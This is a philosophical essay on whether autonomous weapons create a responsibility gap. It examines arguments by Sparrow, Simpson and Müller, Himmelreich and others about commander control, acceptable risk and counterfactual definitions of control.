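Simpson and Müller deny that someone must be to blame whenever a weapon kills a person it shouldn't have killed. They start from engineering. A bridge has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it ought to have given what the bridge is worth, what greater strength would cost, how bad a collapse would be and who would suffer. Suppose a bridge collapses after rain so heavy that it comes only once in 300 years. If the money needed to make the bridge survive such rain would have done more good elsewhere, any deaths are tragic but no one's fault.

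With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product was reliable enough. Simpson and Müller use the malaria drug mefloquine as an example. Suppose the drug is reliable enough if it makes at most one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. If a patient named Andy hallucinates, that doesn't tell us whether the drug meets this standard, because we would need to know how many other patients did. If it does meet the standard, the company is not to blame for Andy's hallucinations. But Simpson and Müller think the company is still responsible for them, because it sells something it knows can do serious harm. They also think it may owe him compensation.

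They treat autonomous weapons the same way. Public authorities set the required reliability, engineers build to it, and commanders use the weapon only within its specified limits. Anyone who fails in one of these duties is to blame for the wrongful deaths that result. But if everyone does what they should, and a permissible weapon still attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, no one is to blame for that non-combatant's death, even though the victim had a right not to be attacked.

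One could object that no such error rate is permissible, because the army protects its own soldiers by shifting risk onto foreign civilians who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller compare this to a *Wind in the Willows* world in which only toads have cars and the rats, badgers and moles walk. To answer the objection, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face some risk of death and a government can choose between policies. They add policies G and H to Lenman's E and F.

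| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but to protect everybody else it exposes a million people to five times the risk they would face if the government did nothing. On Lenman's view, F is objectionable because precautions must aim at the safety of each person affected. Under G, nobody is worse off than if the government did nothing, although some people gain more than others. H would share the gains equally, but Simpson and Müller think armies have no equivalent of H, because robots necessarily spare the soldiers they replace while civilians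 still face some risk.

Using autonomous weapons resembles G only if it makes foreign civilians safer. Simpson and Müller require that a civilian's risk of unjust death be lower when the attacking forces include autonomous weapons than when they are all human, and also as low as is technologically feasible. They call it a deep and difficult question whether autonomous weapons are likely to lower the risk, but think some could meet both conditions, most obviously in places with few civilians, such as under water.

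This is a good answer to the appeals to deterrence and the rules of war. It gives regulators, engineers and commanders duties of their own, which a court could punish them for neglecting. The law could go further and make someone liable for every failure. Simpson and Müller think this might do much to reduce unjust deaths, although it would bring back Sparrow's worry about punishing people unfairly.

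It also partly meets the demand for respect. If an army can justify a risk to a civilian in terms of her own interests, it isn't treating her like vermin. Simpson and Müller's further reply about respect is less convincing. They expect people to get used to robots, as they got used to supermarket self-checkouts, and to stop finding it disrespectful to leave killing to a machine. After all, hardly anyone now thinks it disrespectful to kill with artillery. But an officer still gives the order to fire artillery, so the fact that we got used to it doesn't show that we could get used to nobody being responsible for its use.

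For the family, the drug company case is more helpful than the bridge case. If an army is responsible for a wrongful death in the way the company is responsible for Andy's hallucinations, the family has someone to question, even though nobody is to blame.

The conditions on r1 and r2 concern only civilians, and a drone could be safer for civilians than a human pilot while being much worse at recognising when soldiers are surrendering. A regulator would presumably have to set a separate tolerance level for that mistake and test the drone against it, which would be hard if the drone kept learning after the tests.

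Sebastian Köhler reached a similar conclusion in 2020 by comparing AI systems to animals. He thinks people are responsible for what AI systems do in the way that they are responsible for animals they train and use as instruments, such as police dogs and racehorses. A person who fails to take the necessary precautions is responsible for the harm that results, and a person who uses the animal for a purpose that risks harm is often responsible too. If everyone took proper care, the harm was an accident, and Köhler sees no moral problem in nobody being responsible.

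Fewer deaths caused by autonomous weapons may count as accidents than this comparison first suggests. An armed drone's purpose is to kill, so by Köhler's standard the person who used it will often be responsible. This gives Köhler a reason to doubt that autonomous weapons typically leave a responsibility gap, whatever we think of Sparrow's principle. Some deaths would still be accidents, but calling them accidents doesn't give the relatives an explanation. If a police dog mauled a passer-by despite careful training, we would still expect the police to explain to the family why they had used a dog there.

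### Accident or indirect blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that when a machine does harm, either blame isn't fitting, so nothing is missing, or someone is indirectly at fault and can be blamed. If they are right, neither case leaves the responsibility gap that Sparrow describes. They list three things that can defeat blame. A person may have a justification, such as having to look after a sick mother instead of helping a friend move house as promised, or an excuse, such as dizziness or coercion. A person may also be exempt, as young children are, because they lack the abilities that blame requires.

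They compare their drunk driver with a sober one who crashes because the sun is in her eyes. Unlike him, she exposed other people only to an acceptable risk, so her crash is blameless, however terrible it is. They would judge a drone by the same test, although they allow that we might demand a lower level of risk from a machine than from a human being. If the drone was too dangerous to use, whoever built, approved or sent it did something wrong before anyone died.

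The dilemma seriously challenges the appeal to deterrence. One might worry that a general could send autonomous weapons to commit massacres for which nobody would be responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply to a similar worry about organisations and technology companies that someone who sets up a machine to do wrong so as to escape blame is, for that very reason, indirectly to blame. The same applies to the general, who in principle would not escape blame. But deterrence also depends on whether a court could prove what the general intended.

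The dilemma has less force against respect and the relatives' claim, because a commander who is not to blame may still owe the family an account of what she did. Calling every blameless killing an accident also seems strained. Suppose Sparrow's machine bombs the soldiers in revenge. If it is exempt from blame, as a small child would be, and everyone involved took proper care, then nobody is to blame, yet the machine killed the soldiers on purpose. That makes their deaths unlike a crash caused by sunlight. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could answer that this affects how we describe the deaths but doesn't give us anyone to blame. That seems right, but Sparrow could accept it and still ask why an army should be allowed to hand such decisions to something exempt from blame. To answer him, they would have to show that the risk was acceptable, and his appeal to respect is meant to show that low risk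 isn't enough.

### Gaps that armies already tolerate

In 2019, Patrick Taylor Smith argued that human armies already routinely cause deaths for which no one is accountable. He accepted that autonomous weapons may well act in ways their commanders neither ordered nor foresaw, but argued that the same is true of human soldiers. Dan Saxon had made a similar point in 2016 about the complex weapons that armies already use. He thought it ironic that people worry about accountability for autonomous drones while tolerating gaps in accountability elsewhere.

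A practice isn't right just because armies tolerate it. Sparrow can say that existing gaps are wrong too, as he does about landmines. The comparison is a stronger objection to the argument from deterrence, which is a claim about consequences. If courts already fail to punish most of the people who kill civilians unlawfully, autonomous weapons make matters worse only to the extent that they increase the number who go unpunished. They might even reduce that number. Saxon suggests that recordings made by autonomous drones could eventually make individual criminal responsibility easier to establish. Such recordings would help when nobody knows who did what, and they could give relatives some of the facts they want, but they wouldn't show that the commander had enough control to be responsible.

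Whether the comparison with ordinary war also undermines the other grounds depends on what ordinary war lacks. Suppose a frightened soldier at a checkpoint reasonably mistakes a farmer's phone for a detonator and shoots him. Perhaps nobody is to blame, so if a gap in blame is enough to condemn a way of fighting, it condemns much of human warfare too. But the soldier can still tell the farmer's family what he saw and why he fired. If the army replaced him with a drone, it would need someone else to answer the family, most obviously the commander.

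## Why the commander is said to lack control

The commander is the obvious person to answer the families' questions. Her excuse is the control premise, that she had too little control over the harm. Defenders of the premise have four grounds for it, which they often run together:

- The drone decides for reasons of its own, so her orders influence what it does without determining it.
- The drone learns, so nobody can predict what it will do.
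- The drone acts too fast, or too far out of contact, for her to step in.
- No human approved the particular attack.

All of this could be true of the drone that bombed the surrendering soldiers. But the commander might lack control over the drone's decision, meaning whether its software picks these men as targets, over this attack, meaning whether bombs fall on them, or over whether the mission kills anybody it shouldn't. A commander with a live video feed and a recall button may be unable to control what the software picks but still able to stop the attack. If she sends ten error-prone drones with no radio link over a crowded town, she can't control which attacks they make, but she can be nearly certain that they will kill some civilians if she sends them and none if she doesn't.

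The responsibility gap argument requires that the commander lack control over whether any wrongful killing occurs. Lacking control over who dies is not enough to excuse her. An officer who orders a bombardment can't control which house a stray shell hits, yet Sparrow holds that officer responsible. Himmelreich therefore states the control premise as a claim about whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, not about whom they harm.

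The commander could have prevented the drone from killing the wrong people by leaving it in its hangar, but this is a very weak kind of control. A murderer's parents could have prevented the murder by not having children, and nobody thinks this gave them control over whether their son killed. So a defender of the control premise can fairly require that the commander also have some influence over how likely the drone is to kill the wrong people once she sends it.

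### The machine's own reasons

Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to act for reasons, not at random. Those reasons depend on internal states resembling beliefs, desires and values, some of which the machine can revise for itself. The order to patrol the region and engage legitimate targets then only partly determines what the drone does. Its experience and values matter too, so the same order could lead one drone to accept a surrender and another to bomb the column.

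This is a good reason to think that the commander doesn't control the drone's decision. If she can't intervene, she doesn't control the attack either. But her orders can still strongly affect whether anyone dies wrongly, even if they don't determine any single decision. In 2016 Sparrow himself argued that autonomous weapons might be very reliable in limited settings with few civilian targets, such as hunting submarines. A commander who chooses between sending a drone to open sea and sending it to a town strongly influences how many people die wrongly, whatever the drone's reasons are. She has less influence over the mistake in the imaginary case, since confining a drone to a small area may not, in Sparrow's view, make it any better at recognising surrender.

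It is also doubtful that the reasons are the machine's own. Sparrow allows in a footnote to the 2007 paper that they may result from a calculation over factors people programmed the machine to consider, such as preserving friendly forces or attacking enemy morale. A drone that bombs prisoners because its makers programmed it to attack enemy morale is pursuing their aim in a way they didn't want. Simpson and Müller suggest that the important difference is whether a system can choose its own ends. A simpler system may do something equivalent to weighing reasons, but its programmers have fixed its ends.

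In 2016 Sparrow was more cautious about which weapons his argument covers. He suspected that it depended on a richer notion of autonomy than the definition he was then using. He thought it likely that at least some of the planned weapons would have no agency at all and would arguably just transmit their commanders' intentions. He was still tempted to think that a machine could have enough agency to disrupt this transmission without being a moral agent. But a weapon can select and attack targets without having aims of its own, so this reason for the control premise probably doesn't apply to most weapons that meet the military definition.

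### Learning

Matthias illustrates the loss of control with a vehicle on Mars. In one version, a technician on Earth steers it by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for the loss. In another version, the vehicle learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it later avoids ground that looks difficult. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator can say that he didn't steer it there, and the programmer can say that the software was sound and relied on what the vehicle had learned since landing. A drone might similarly have learned from earlier missions that men standing close together in the open are usually about to attack.

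Perhaps nobody could have predicted the drone's decision, and therefore this attack, but being unable to predict something is different from being unable to control it. Someone who presses a button that launches one of six fireworks at random can't predict which will go up, but controls whether one does. Matthias connects the two by saying that people have control, in the sense responsibility requires, only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose among alternatives. This makes the epistemic condition for responsibility part of the control condition. If we keep the conditions separate, much of his case is about what the commander could have foreseen.

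A commander, like a programmer, may know the drone's error rate even if she can't tell which of its decisions will be wrong. Her control is more seriously threatened if the drone keeps learning in the field, because the error rate engineers measured in March may be a poor guide to its error rate in June. If she no longer knows which regions or missions make mistakes more likely, choosing between them gives her little control over whether the drone kills the wrong people. This is probably the best support for the control premise, but it covers only weapons that keep changing after their tests. Sending a weapon whose error rate nobody knows also seems more reckless than excusable. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that the unpredictability of autonomous weapons, including those that learn, need not make their use morally unacceptable under some restricted conditions. A commander who can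 impose such restrictions has some control over the risk even when she can't predict the weapon's choices.

### Speed and lost contact

Armies could try to keep the commander in control by having a human approve every attack. While researching his 2007 paper, Sparrow contacted the manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems project, a plan for a largely robotic force, who was quick to insist that the army would do this. Sparrow doubts that such a policy can last. The pressures that lead armies to build autonomous weapons, such as jamming and the speed of air combat, also push them to let the weapons choose their own targets. Once one state has weapons that can attack without human approval, its rivals have a strong incentive to build them too.

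Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, describes a similar pressure on the US military, where China's efforts to make decisions faster than humans can react have raised fears that hesitating will be dangerous. For Filler, the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use the machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. Filler is less worried about what commanders will be unable to do under this pressure.

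Speed and radio silence show only that the commander can't stop this attack after launch, not that she lacked control before it. Someone who drops a brick from a motorway bridge can't call it back either. The technician in Matthias's first Mars example seems innocent because driving on Mars is risky and he did it properly. If he had driven at full speed towards a sandstorm he could see coming, the 20-minute delay wouldn't excuse him, because he knew about the delay when he set off.

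The commander has a better excuse if she had no real choice about using the weapon. Suppose missiles will reach her ship in seconds and only an autonomous system can respond in time. Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who could actually have chosen not to deploy the weapon, so it doesn't cover her, and the control premise might be true of her. But somebody presumably decided earlier to send the ship to sea with no alternative to that system, so it wouldn't follow that nobody had control.

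### Nobody approved the attack

Some writers treat approval as part of what control means. Himmelreich cites a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Moyes, who require a human order before a weapon moves from one attack to the next. By this standard, a commander who sends a drone to patrol a large region and loses contact with it doesn't control its attacks.

The requirement has some appeal, because if nobody approved the attack, no human being considered these men and decided to kill them, which Sparrow thinks appears profoundly disrespectful. But approval is a poor guide to whether someone controls wrongful killing. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who decides to fire but relies on a display that uses artificial intelligence to mark aircraft as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the display is wrong. This pilot may well have less control over whether he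 kills the wrong people than a commander who approves no particular attack but sends a well-tested drone to a place without civilians.

### Smart weapons and stray shells

Sparrow considers a simple case for holding the commander responsible, based on a comparison with long-range artillery. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is still responsible for the decision to fire if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow grants that if a weapon's autonomy only meant that people can't always predict it, using the weapon might be similar enough to firing artillery for the commander to be responsible. Himmelreich quotes this concession in a footnote to support his own view that unpredictability doesn't excuse the commander. But the concession applies only if autonomy is no more than unpredictability, which Sparrow goes on to deny.

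Sparrow objects that the comparison treats "smart" weapons as if they were "dumb" ones. If autonomy only limited how well we can predict a weapon, he argues, we should be less confident that more autonomous weapons will attack the targets we intend. Yet people normally think smart weapons are more reliable than dumb ones, and some critics think this makes them morally better. He concludes that autonomy must involve more than unpredictability.

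This argument does not account for weapons that are more reliable than artillery but still carry a known risk. Suppose that 10 of every 100 shells kill someone they shouldn't, but only 2 of every 100 drone strikes do. The drone is much more reliable, but it may be less predictable in one respect, because stray shells tend to land near the target, whereas the drone's mistaken strikes might happen anywhere in the region.

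A commander who knows that 2 strikes in 100 go wrong accepts that risk when she sends the drone, just as an artillery officer accepts a risk of 10 in 100. The lower risk may make her decision easier to justify, but it is still her decision. Similarly, a surgeon who switches to a safer operation is still responsible for exposing her patients to the risk that remains. So we can hold the commander responsible for taking the risk even though her drone errs less often than artillery.

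Sparrow could reply that, whatever the size of the risk, a drone differs from a shell blown off course by wind because the drone chooses its target. He says that the more autonomous a weapon is, the more it is true that it "could" attack the wrong target, and admits that this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious". If it means only that there is some chance of a wrongful attack, the drone is like artillery. If it means "could" in the sense that a murderer could have acted differently, explaining it requires a theory of free will, which Sparrow says is too large a topic for his paper. His reply therefore depends on the idea that a real choice by the machine would relieve the commander of responsibility, however well she knew the risk.

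Sparrow's remarks on weapons of mass destruction make this harder to accept. He gives two reasons for holding their users responsible, which are that civilian deaths are to be expected and that there is no other plausible candidate. He adds that perhaps neither reason applies to autonomous weapons. But a commander who has read the drone's test results should expect some wrongful deaths, and Sparrow later argues that neither the programmers nor the machine would be a suitable candidate. His own reasons therefore seem to support holding the commander responsible.

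### Child soldiers

Sparrow uses child soldiers to show how an agent's choice might relieve others of responsibility even if the agent isn't responsible either. A child assassin, he says, might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, so he doesn't think the problem is unreliability. The child will probably kill the right person but might not, and Sparrow thinks this possibility is inherent in the child's capacity to act autonomously. He says that no one is in control of child armies like those in Angola and Liberia, and that no one is responsible when they kill civilians.

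In the assassin example, however, the person who sends the child seems to have a lot of control. If sending a child is the most reliable way to kill the enemy, the sender's decision to give the order largely determines whether the enemy dies. And if the child panics and shoots a servant instead, the sender still chose to put a frightened child with a gun in that house. The child's capacity for choice probably doesn't excuse the adult who exploited it.

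Joseph Kony's purpose was unjust killing, but Simpson and Müller doubt that this alone makes their comparison with him misleading, since they think that arming children is negligent even for a permissible task. This answer is weaker for a commander whose drone has passed demanding tests, since she may not have been negligent. So the comparison shows that someone who arms others can't escape responsibility just by pointing out that those others made their own choices, but it doesn't show that a careful commander is responsible.

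### Does an agent's choice shield others?

Sparrow also claims, more generally, that when an agent acts autonomously, its actions originate in it and reflect its own ends, so no one else can be held responsible for them. If this were true, the commander would not be responsible for the drone's actions once it counted as autonomous, and there would be no need to ask about prediction, speed or approval.

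Suppose a woman pays a man to murder her business partner, and he chooses the day and the method himself. He could have refused, or kept the money and done nothing. The murder is fully his own act, but the woman is plainly responsible too. Simpson and Müller likewise argue that those who prepare and commission an agent to kill unjustly are responsible, whether or not the agent is fully autonomous. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long dealt with people who direct others towards bad ends, and has developed doctrines for holding them responsible.

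Sparrow admits in a footnote that his claim is an oversimplification, since other people may be responsible for the circumstances in which an agent acts, or for helping, and may share some responsibility for the outcome. He still insists that an autonomous agent is the author of its own actions and that this prevents us from attributing responsibility for them to others. He might mean that the woman is responsible for the death but not for the act of pulling the trigger. That is plausible, but it doesn't support the responsibility gap argument, because the commander could then be responsible for the soldiers' deaths without being responsible for the drone's act of bombing them.

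A defender could instead restrict the claim to things the agent wasn't asked to do. If the hired killer stops on his way home to shoot a man who owes him money, the woman doesn't seem responsible for that death. Simpson and Müller similarly read Sparrow as holding that a commander is responsible for what happens when a subordinate obeys, but not when the subordinate disobeys. The drone was ordered to engage legitimate targets, which the surrendering soldiers were not.

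This is a better claim, but it fits Sparrow's version of the surrendering soldiers much better than Himmelreich's. Sparrow's drone bombs the prisoners in revenge, so it has an aim of its own, like the killer who settles a debt. In Himmelreich's version, the drone mistakes them for fighters and is still trying to do what the commander asked. That is more like a killer who goes to the right house but shoots the partner's twin brother, and we would hardly excuse the woman who hired him because of his mistake. Even deliberate departures don't always excuse the person who hired the killer. She accepted the risk if she hired him knowing that on one job in ten he also kills a bystander for his own reasons.

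The defender could restrict the claim further, to departures that nobody could have foreseen. It would then be true in many cases, but only because the departures were unforeseeable, and an unforeseeable gust of wind would excuse the commander just as well. The defender could also restrict the claim to people with lawful aims, since the woman wanted a murder and the commander didn't. This difference matters a great deal for blame but not for control, because meaning well doesn't change how much influence the commander has over what the drone does.

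There is also reason to doubt that a drone's choice could relieve anyone of responsibility, even if a person's choice sometimes can. When an adult freely decides to do wrong, his choice may relieve others because he takes on the responsibility himself. Sparrow says that autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand, and this fits the hired killer well. But a drone can't take on responsibility, so it's unclear why its choice should relieve the commander of hers. Sparrow answers by putting the drone in his category between tools and moral agents, but that describes what he needs to show without giving a reason to believe it.

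The parents of the boys who killed James Bulger are excused because they had no reason to expect a killing and did nothing to arrange one. It may look as if the boys' choice relieves the parents of responsibility, but a roof tile makes no choices, and the parents would be just as free of responsibility if a loose tile had fallen from their roof and killed him when they had no reason to check the roof.

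## Control defined as an outcome that follows the order

Two people can agree about everything the drone and its commander did and still disagree about whether she had control, because they mean different things by the word. Himmelreich therefore defines it. On his definition, which he calls robust tracking control, a person has control over whether an outcome occurs if three things are true:

1. There is an order that the person can give.
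2. If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
3. If she did not give the order, the outcome would occur in no relevantly similar situation.

A visitor has this kind of control over a working doorbell, which rings whenever she presses the button and never otherwise. If a loose wire means the bell rings only sometimes when she presses the button, she fails item 2, the with-order clause. If passing lorries also set it off, she fails item 3, the without-order clause. With O for giving the order and x for the outcome, the clauses are O □→ x and ¬O □→ ¬x, where □→ means "if this were so, that would be so" and ¬ means "not".

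Himmelreich uses "order" loosely. An order to a drone will most likely be a description of the mission in a form its software can parse, and some kinds of control don't involve orders.

The definition leaves out the content of the order, what the commander wants and what she knows. If a faulty drone bombed its own base whenever she told it to patrol, she would have control over whether it bombed the base. Himmelreich leaves out the content of the order on purpose, so that people can have control over outcomes they didn't intend. Leaving out knowledge keeps control separate from foresight, so the officer with the rewired recall button has control over whether the bombs fall.

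### Tracking and making a difference

Himmelreich adapts the two clauses from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Nozick thought that a person knows something only if her belief "tracks" the truth. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that in reasonably similar situations she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, but she doesn't know the time, because she would have believed the same thing an hour later. Himmelreich's definition requires the facts to follow the order, as Nozick's theory requires the belief to follow the facts.

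A theory of causation is an even closer model. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies say that one property makes a difference to another if the second is present in all relevantly similar situations that have the first and absent in all those that lack it. List co-supervised Himmelreich's doctoral thesis, *Agency as difference-making* (2015), which argues that agents are responsible for their actions because of a causal relation.

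List and Menzies use the example of a man who takes a contraceptive pill and doesn't get pregnant. Men don't get pregnant whether or not they take the pill, so it makes no difference. Himmelreich excludes similar cases by requiring that the outcome would not occur without the order. This requirement also makes the definition stricter than one on which a commander has control over whatever her order makes more likely.

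Another of their examples, taken from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a crimson target. The target's being red makes a difference to whether the pigeon pecks, but its being crimson doesn't, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Being crimson is too specific a cause, and an effect can be too specific as well. If the pigeon pecks at a different spot each time, the redness makes a difference to whether it pecks, but not to whether it pecks at a particular spot. Himmelreich thinks the commander's order relates to the bombing of a particular target in the same way.

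### Which situations are similar

On David Lewis's standard theory of "if" sentences about what would happen, the with-order clause would exclude almost nothing. Lewis held that no other situation is as similar to the actual one as it is to itself. So if the commander gave the order and the drone bombed the column, it would automatically be true that the drone would bomb the column if she gave the order. The same would hold for anything else that happened to follow. List and Menzies, and also Himmelreich, reject this part of the theory and count some slightly different situations as equally similar.

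A story by Lewis, retold by List and Menzies, shows why this is sensible. Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that wins somebody a job. The rival candidate takes a job in a distant city instead, where she meets her husband, and they have children and grandchildren. Without the letter, these descendants would never have existed, so they would never have died. Yet it seems wrong to say that the letter caused their deaths. A small change, such as the rival leaving a party a little earlier, might have kept her from meeting her husband. But small changes wouldn't save somebody shot at point-blank range.

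Himmelreich sets aside the question of which situations are relevantly similar, and List and Menzies think the answer depends on context. But whether the commander has control can depend on that answer. Suppose the drone's software always gives the same output for the same input. If situations are similar only when the light, dust and positions of the soldiers are exactly the same, the drone bombs this column in every similar situation where she sends it. She would then have control over the particular bombing, which Himmelreich says she lacks. If similar situations also include blizzards and engine failures, she has control over almost nothing.

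A reasonable rule, though not one Himmelreich states, is to hold fixed whatever someone in the commander's position could have found out before giving the order, and to let the rest vary. The region, the season and the drone's test results would then stay the same, while the exact position of the column would vary. Because the rule depends on what the commander could have found out rather than what she did find out, a commander who never opened the test report would have the same control as one who read it.

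### Bombing a compound and patrolling a region

Himmelreich first applies the definition to a simple case, Command 1. A commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb an enemy compound at a specific time, and it does. If the weapon works reliably, it would bomb the compound in all similar situations in which she gave the order. It wouldn't do so without the order. She therefore has control over whether it bombs the compound, even though she doesn't do the bombing herself. Himmelreich concludes that the general claim that commanders have too little control over what autonomous weapons do is false.

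Defenders of the control premise can accept this. In Command 1, the commander chose the target herself, so the weapon did only what an ordinary guided missile could do. Sparrow already thought such weapons raise no new problem. Command 1 shows how the definition works, but it doesn't refute a premise about weapons that select their own targets.

Command 1 also shows how strict the word "all" is. Real weapons sometimes fail, and if one launch in 1,000 ends with a dud, the commander doesn't satisfy the with-order clause unless launches with duds are excluded from the similar cases. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* recommends asking whether a weapon is reliable for a given task and user, rather than in general. That is a good way to decide which launches to compare, but some of them may still end with duds.

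The strictness of Himmelreich's condition is less of a problem than it might be, because he offers it only as a sufficient condition for control, so someone who doesn't meet it may still have control in another way. A marksman who hits the target with 999 shots out of 1,000 doesn't meet it, though he surely has control over whether he hits the target. Himmelreich needs only a sufficient condition because he is replying to people who think that the commander has no control, or too little, and he can answer them by showing that she has one demanding kind of control.

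In Command 2, the commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets. While out of contact, the weapon finds a potential target that it can attack only immediately, classifies it as legitimate and attacks. The target is legitimate, so there was no mistake, but no human approved this attack. Himmelreich says that, by his definition, the commander doesn't control whether the weapon bombs this particular target, because in some similar situations it would bomb another target or none.

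Strictly, this doesn't follow, because failing to meet a condition that is only sufficient for control doesn't show that someone lacks control. On weaker definitions, such as Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, she may well have control over the particular bombing. But Himmelreich can grant for the sake of argument that she lacks it, because his opponents believe this.

He thinks she still has control over something, and distinguishes two outcomes:

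- **Outcome A:** the weapon bombs this particular target.
- **Outcome B:** the weapon bombs some target or bombs no target.

Himmelreich calls A a particular outcome and B a probabilistic outcome. He represents each as a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could go. Every world in A is also in B, but B contains other worlds too, so A is a strict subset of B. Similarly, in probability theory, rolling a six on a die is a subset of rolling an even number.

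An outcome can be treated as a set of possible worlds. The with-order clause requires the set to contain every similar world in which the commander gives the order, and the without-order clause requires it to contain none in which she doesn't. Enlarging the set can help it satisfy the first clause but can also make it fail the second. Outcome A fails the with-order clause because it leaves out the patrols on which the weapon bombs something else or nothing. Outcome B includes every way the patrol could go. Himmelreich adds that the weapon flies in both outcomes, so B contains no world in which the commander keeps it on the ground. B therefore satisfies both clauses, and the commander has control over it under the definition.

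### A thousand patrols

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose the commander gives her order in 1,000 relevantly similar situations. In 4 of them, the drone bombs this column of surrendering soldiers. In 50 of them, including those 4, it bombs some illegitimate target. In 1,000 similar situations in which she doesn't give the order, it bombs nobody.

| Outcome | Situations with the order | Situations without the order | Does she have robust tracking control? |
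|---|---|---|---|
| The drone bombs this column | 4 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | No |
| The drone bombs some illegitimate target | 50 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | No |
| There is a 5 per cent chance that the drone bombs some illegitimate target | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | Yes |

Both bombings pass the without-order clause but fail the with-order clause by a wide margin. The 5 per cent chance of a wrongful bombing passes both clauses, because people in the region face it whenever she sends the drone and never when she doesn't.

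The 5 per cent can be the chance of a wrongful bombing given what somebody could have found out before launch. In that sense the chance is the same on every patrol, including the ones that end well. This is a reply to the possible objection that a deterministic drone leaves nothing to chance, since the circumstances guarantee a wrongful bombing on 50 patrols and rule one out on the other 950.

The example also suggests that Himmelreich's labels, "particular" and "probabilistic" outcomes, are slightly misleading, because they make control seem to depend on how broadly the outcome is described. The commander has control when the outcome is the chance of a bombing rather than the bombing itself, whether or not the description names the victims. She doesn't have control over whether "the drone bombs some illegitimate target", even though that description is broad. But if the column was somewhere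 in the region on every patrol, she does have control over whether these particular soldiers face a 0.4 per cent chance of being bombed.

Himmelreich also compares the commander's case with one he calls Random Killing, but the two are less alike than they look. In Random Killing, a killer operates a machine that randomly kills exactly one of two victims. He controls whether one of them dies, but not whether victim 1 dies. The death of one or the other satisfies both clauses of the definition. Most of the commander's patrols end without a wrongful bombing, so she has no such control over whether one of her possible victims dies, however many are listed.

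A general who orders many patrols has control closer to the killer's. If each patrol has an independent 5 per cent chance of a wrongful bombing, the chance of at least one in 100 patrols is about 99.4 per cent. Neither the general nor the marksman gets the outcome in quite "all relevantly similar situations". Control over whether people are wrongly killed is therefore easier to show for a whole campaign than for a single mission.

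### Is this only control over deployment?

Himmelreich doesn't discuss one objection to outcome B. He words it as "some target is bombed or no target is bombed", which is true whatever happens, even if the drone never leaves its hangar, so it fails the without-order clause. He adds in a footnote that the drone flies in both outcomes. This solves the problem, but B then amounts to the drone's flying. An unarmed weather drone would also satisfy B, because it flies and bombs no target. If this is all the commander controls, Sparrow has no reason to disagree.

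In one passage Himmelreich describes B differently, as the set of worlds in which the weapon flies and bombs some target. The commander doesn't have control over that outcome, because on some patrols the weapon finds nothing to attack. So she has control over B only on the other reading, in which B is harmless.

B is trivial because its definition guarantees that it occurs whenever the drone flies, whatever the drone is like. We therefore can't infer anything about harm from control over B. The match between B and the commander's order isn't what makes B trivial, because any outcome that passes both clauses occurs exactly when the commander gives the order, if we look only at the relevantly similar situations. In Command 1, the weapon bombs the compound in exactly those similar situations in which the commander orders it to, and this isn't trivial because it depends on the weapon's working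 properly.

A level of risk is a better candidate for the outcome that follows the order. The commander's order carries a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful bombing only because of facts about this drone and this region. The chance would be smaller with a more accurate drone or in an emptier region, and zero with a weather drone. Himmelreich probably has something like this in mind, since he also says that the commander has control over whether some targets "might" be bombed, and over a risk of harm.

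The commander has more than trivial control over the risk, even if he controls it only by deciding whether to deploy the drone. People always control the consequences of their actions by controlling the actions. An arsonist, for example, controls whether a house burns down by deciding whether to light a match, and his control over the fire isn't trivial.

Replacing bombings with risks makes Himmelreich's definition much less demanding, though. He presents it as relatively demanding, and so as a concession to his opponents, because the outcome must follow the order in all similar situations. A bombing rarely meets that requirement, but a chance of harm meets it easily, because almost anything people do creates some chance of almost any harm in every similar situation. Lewis could hardly have controlled who married whom in a distant city, but his letter created a tiny chance of that marriage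 in every similar situation. If outcomes can be chances, the with-order clause rules out very little, and the definition has to rely mostly on the without-order clause to exclude cases.

### Parents

Himmelreich's definition is now broad enough to cover a murderer's parents. Because they could have remained childless, they had control, by his definition, over whether there was a chance that their son would kill, though not over whether he did. The example isn't Himmelreich's, but he ends his paper with the open question of how improbable a particular outcome can be and still be part of a probabilistic outcome.

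Ignoring very small chances would not solve this problem. Suppose the chance that the child kills is 1 in 10,000. A cut-off at 1 in 1,000 would exclude the parents and keep the commander, whose drone has a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful bombing. But it would also exclude an engineer whose skipped inspection creates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a dam will burst. She clearly has control over that risk, so the size of the chance can't be what distinguishes her from the parents.

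Another answer is that the grown child's own free choice takes control away from the parents. But Himmelreich thinks that autonomous weapons make decisions too, so this answer could imply that they take control away from commanders. He could say that only the choices of morally responsible agents take control away from others. But his definition doesn't distinguish between risks that depend on an agent's choice and risks that don't, so he would have to defend this as an addition to it.

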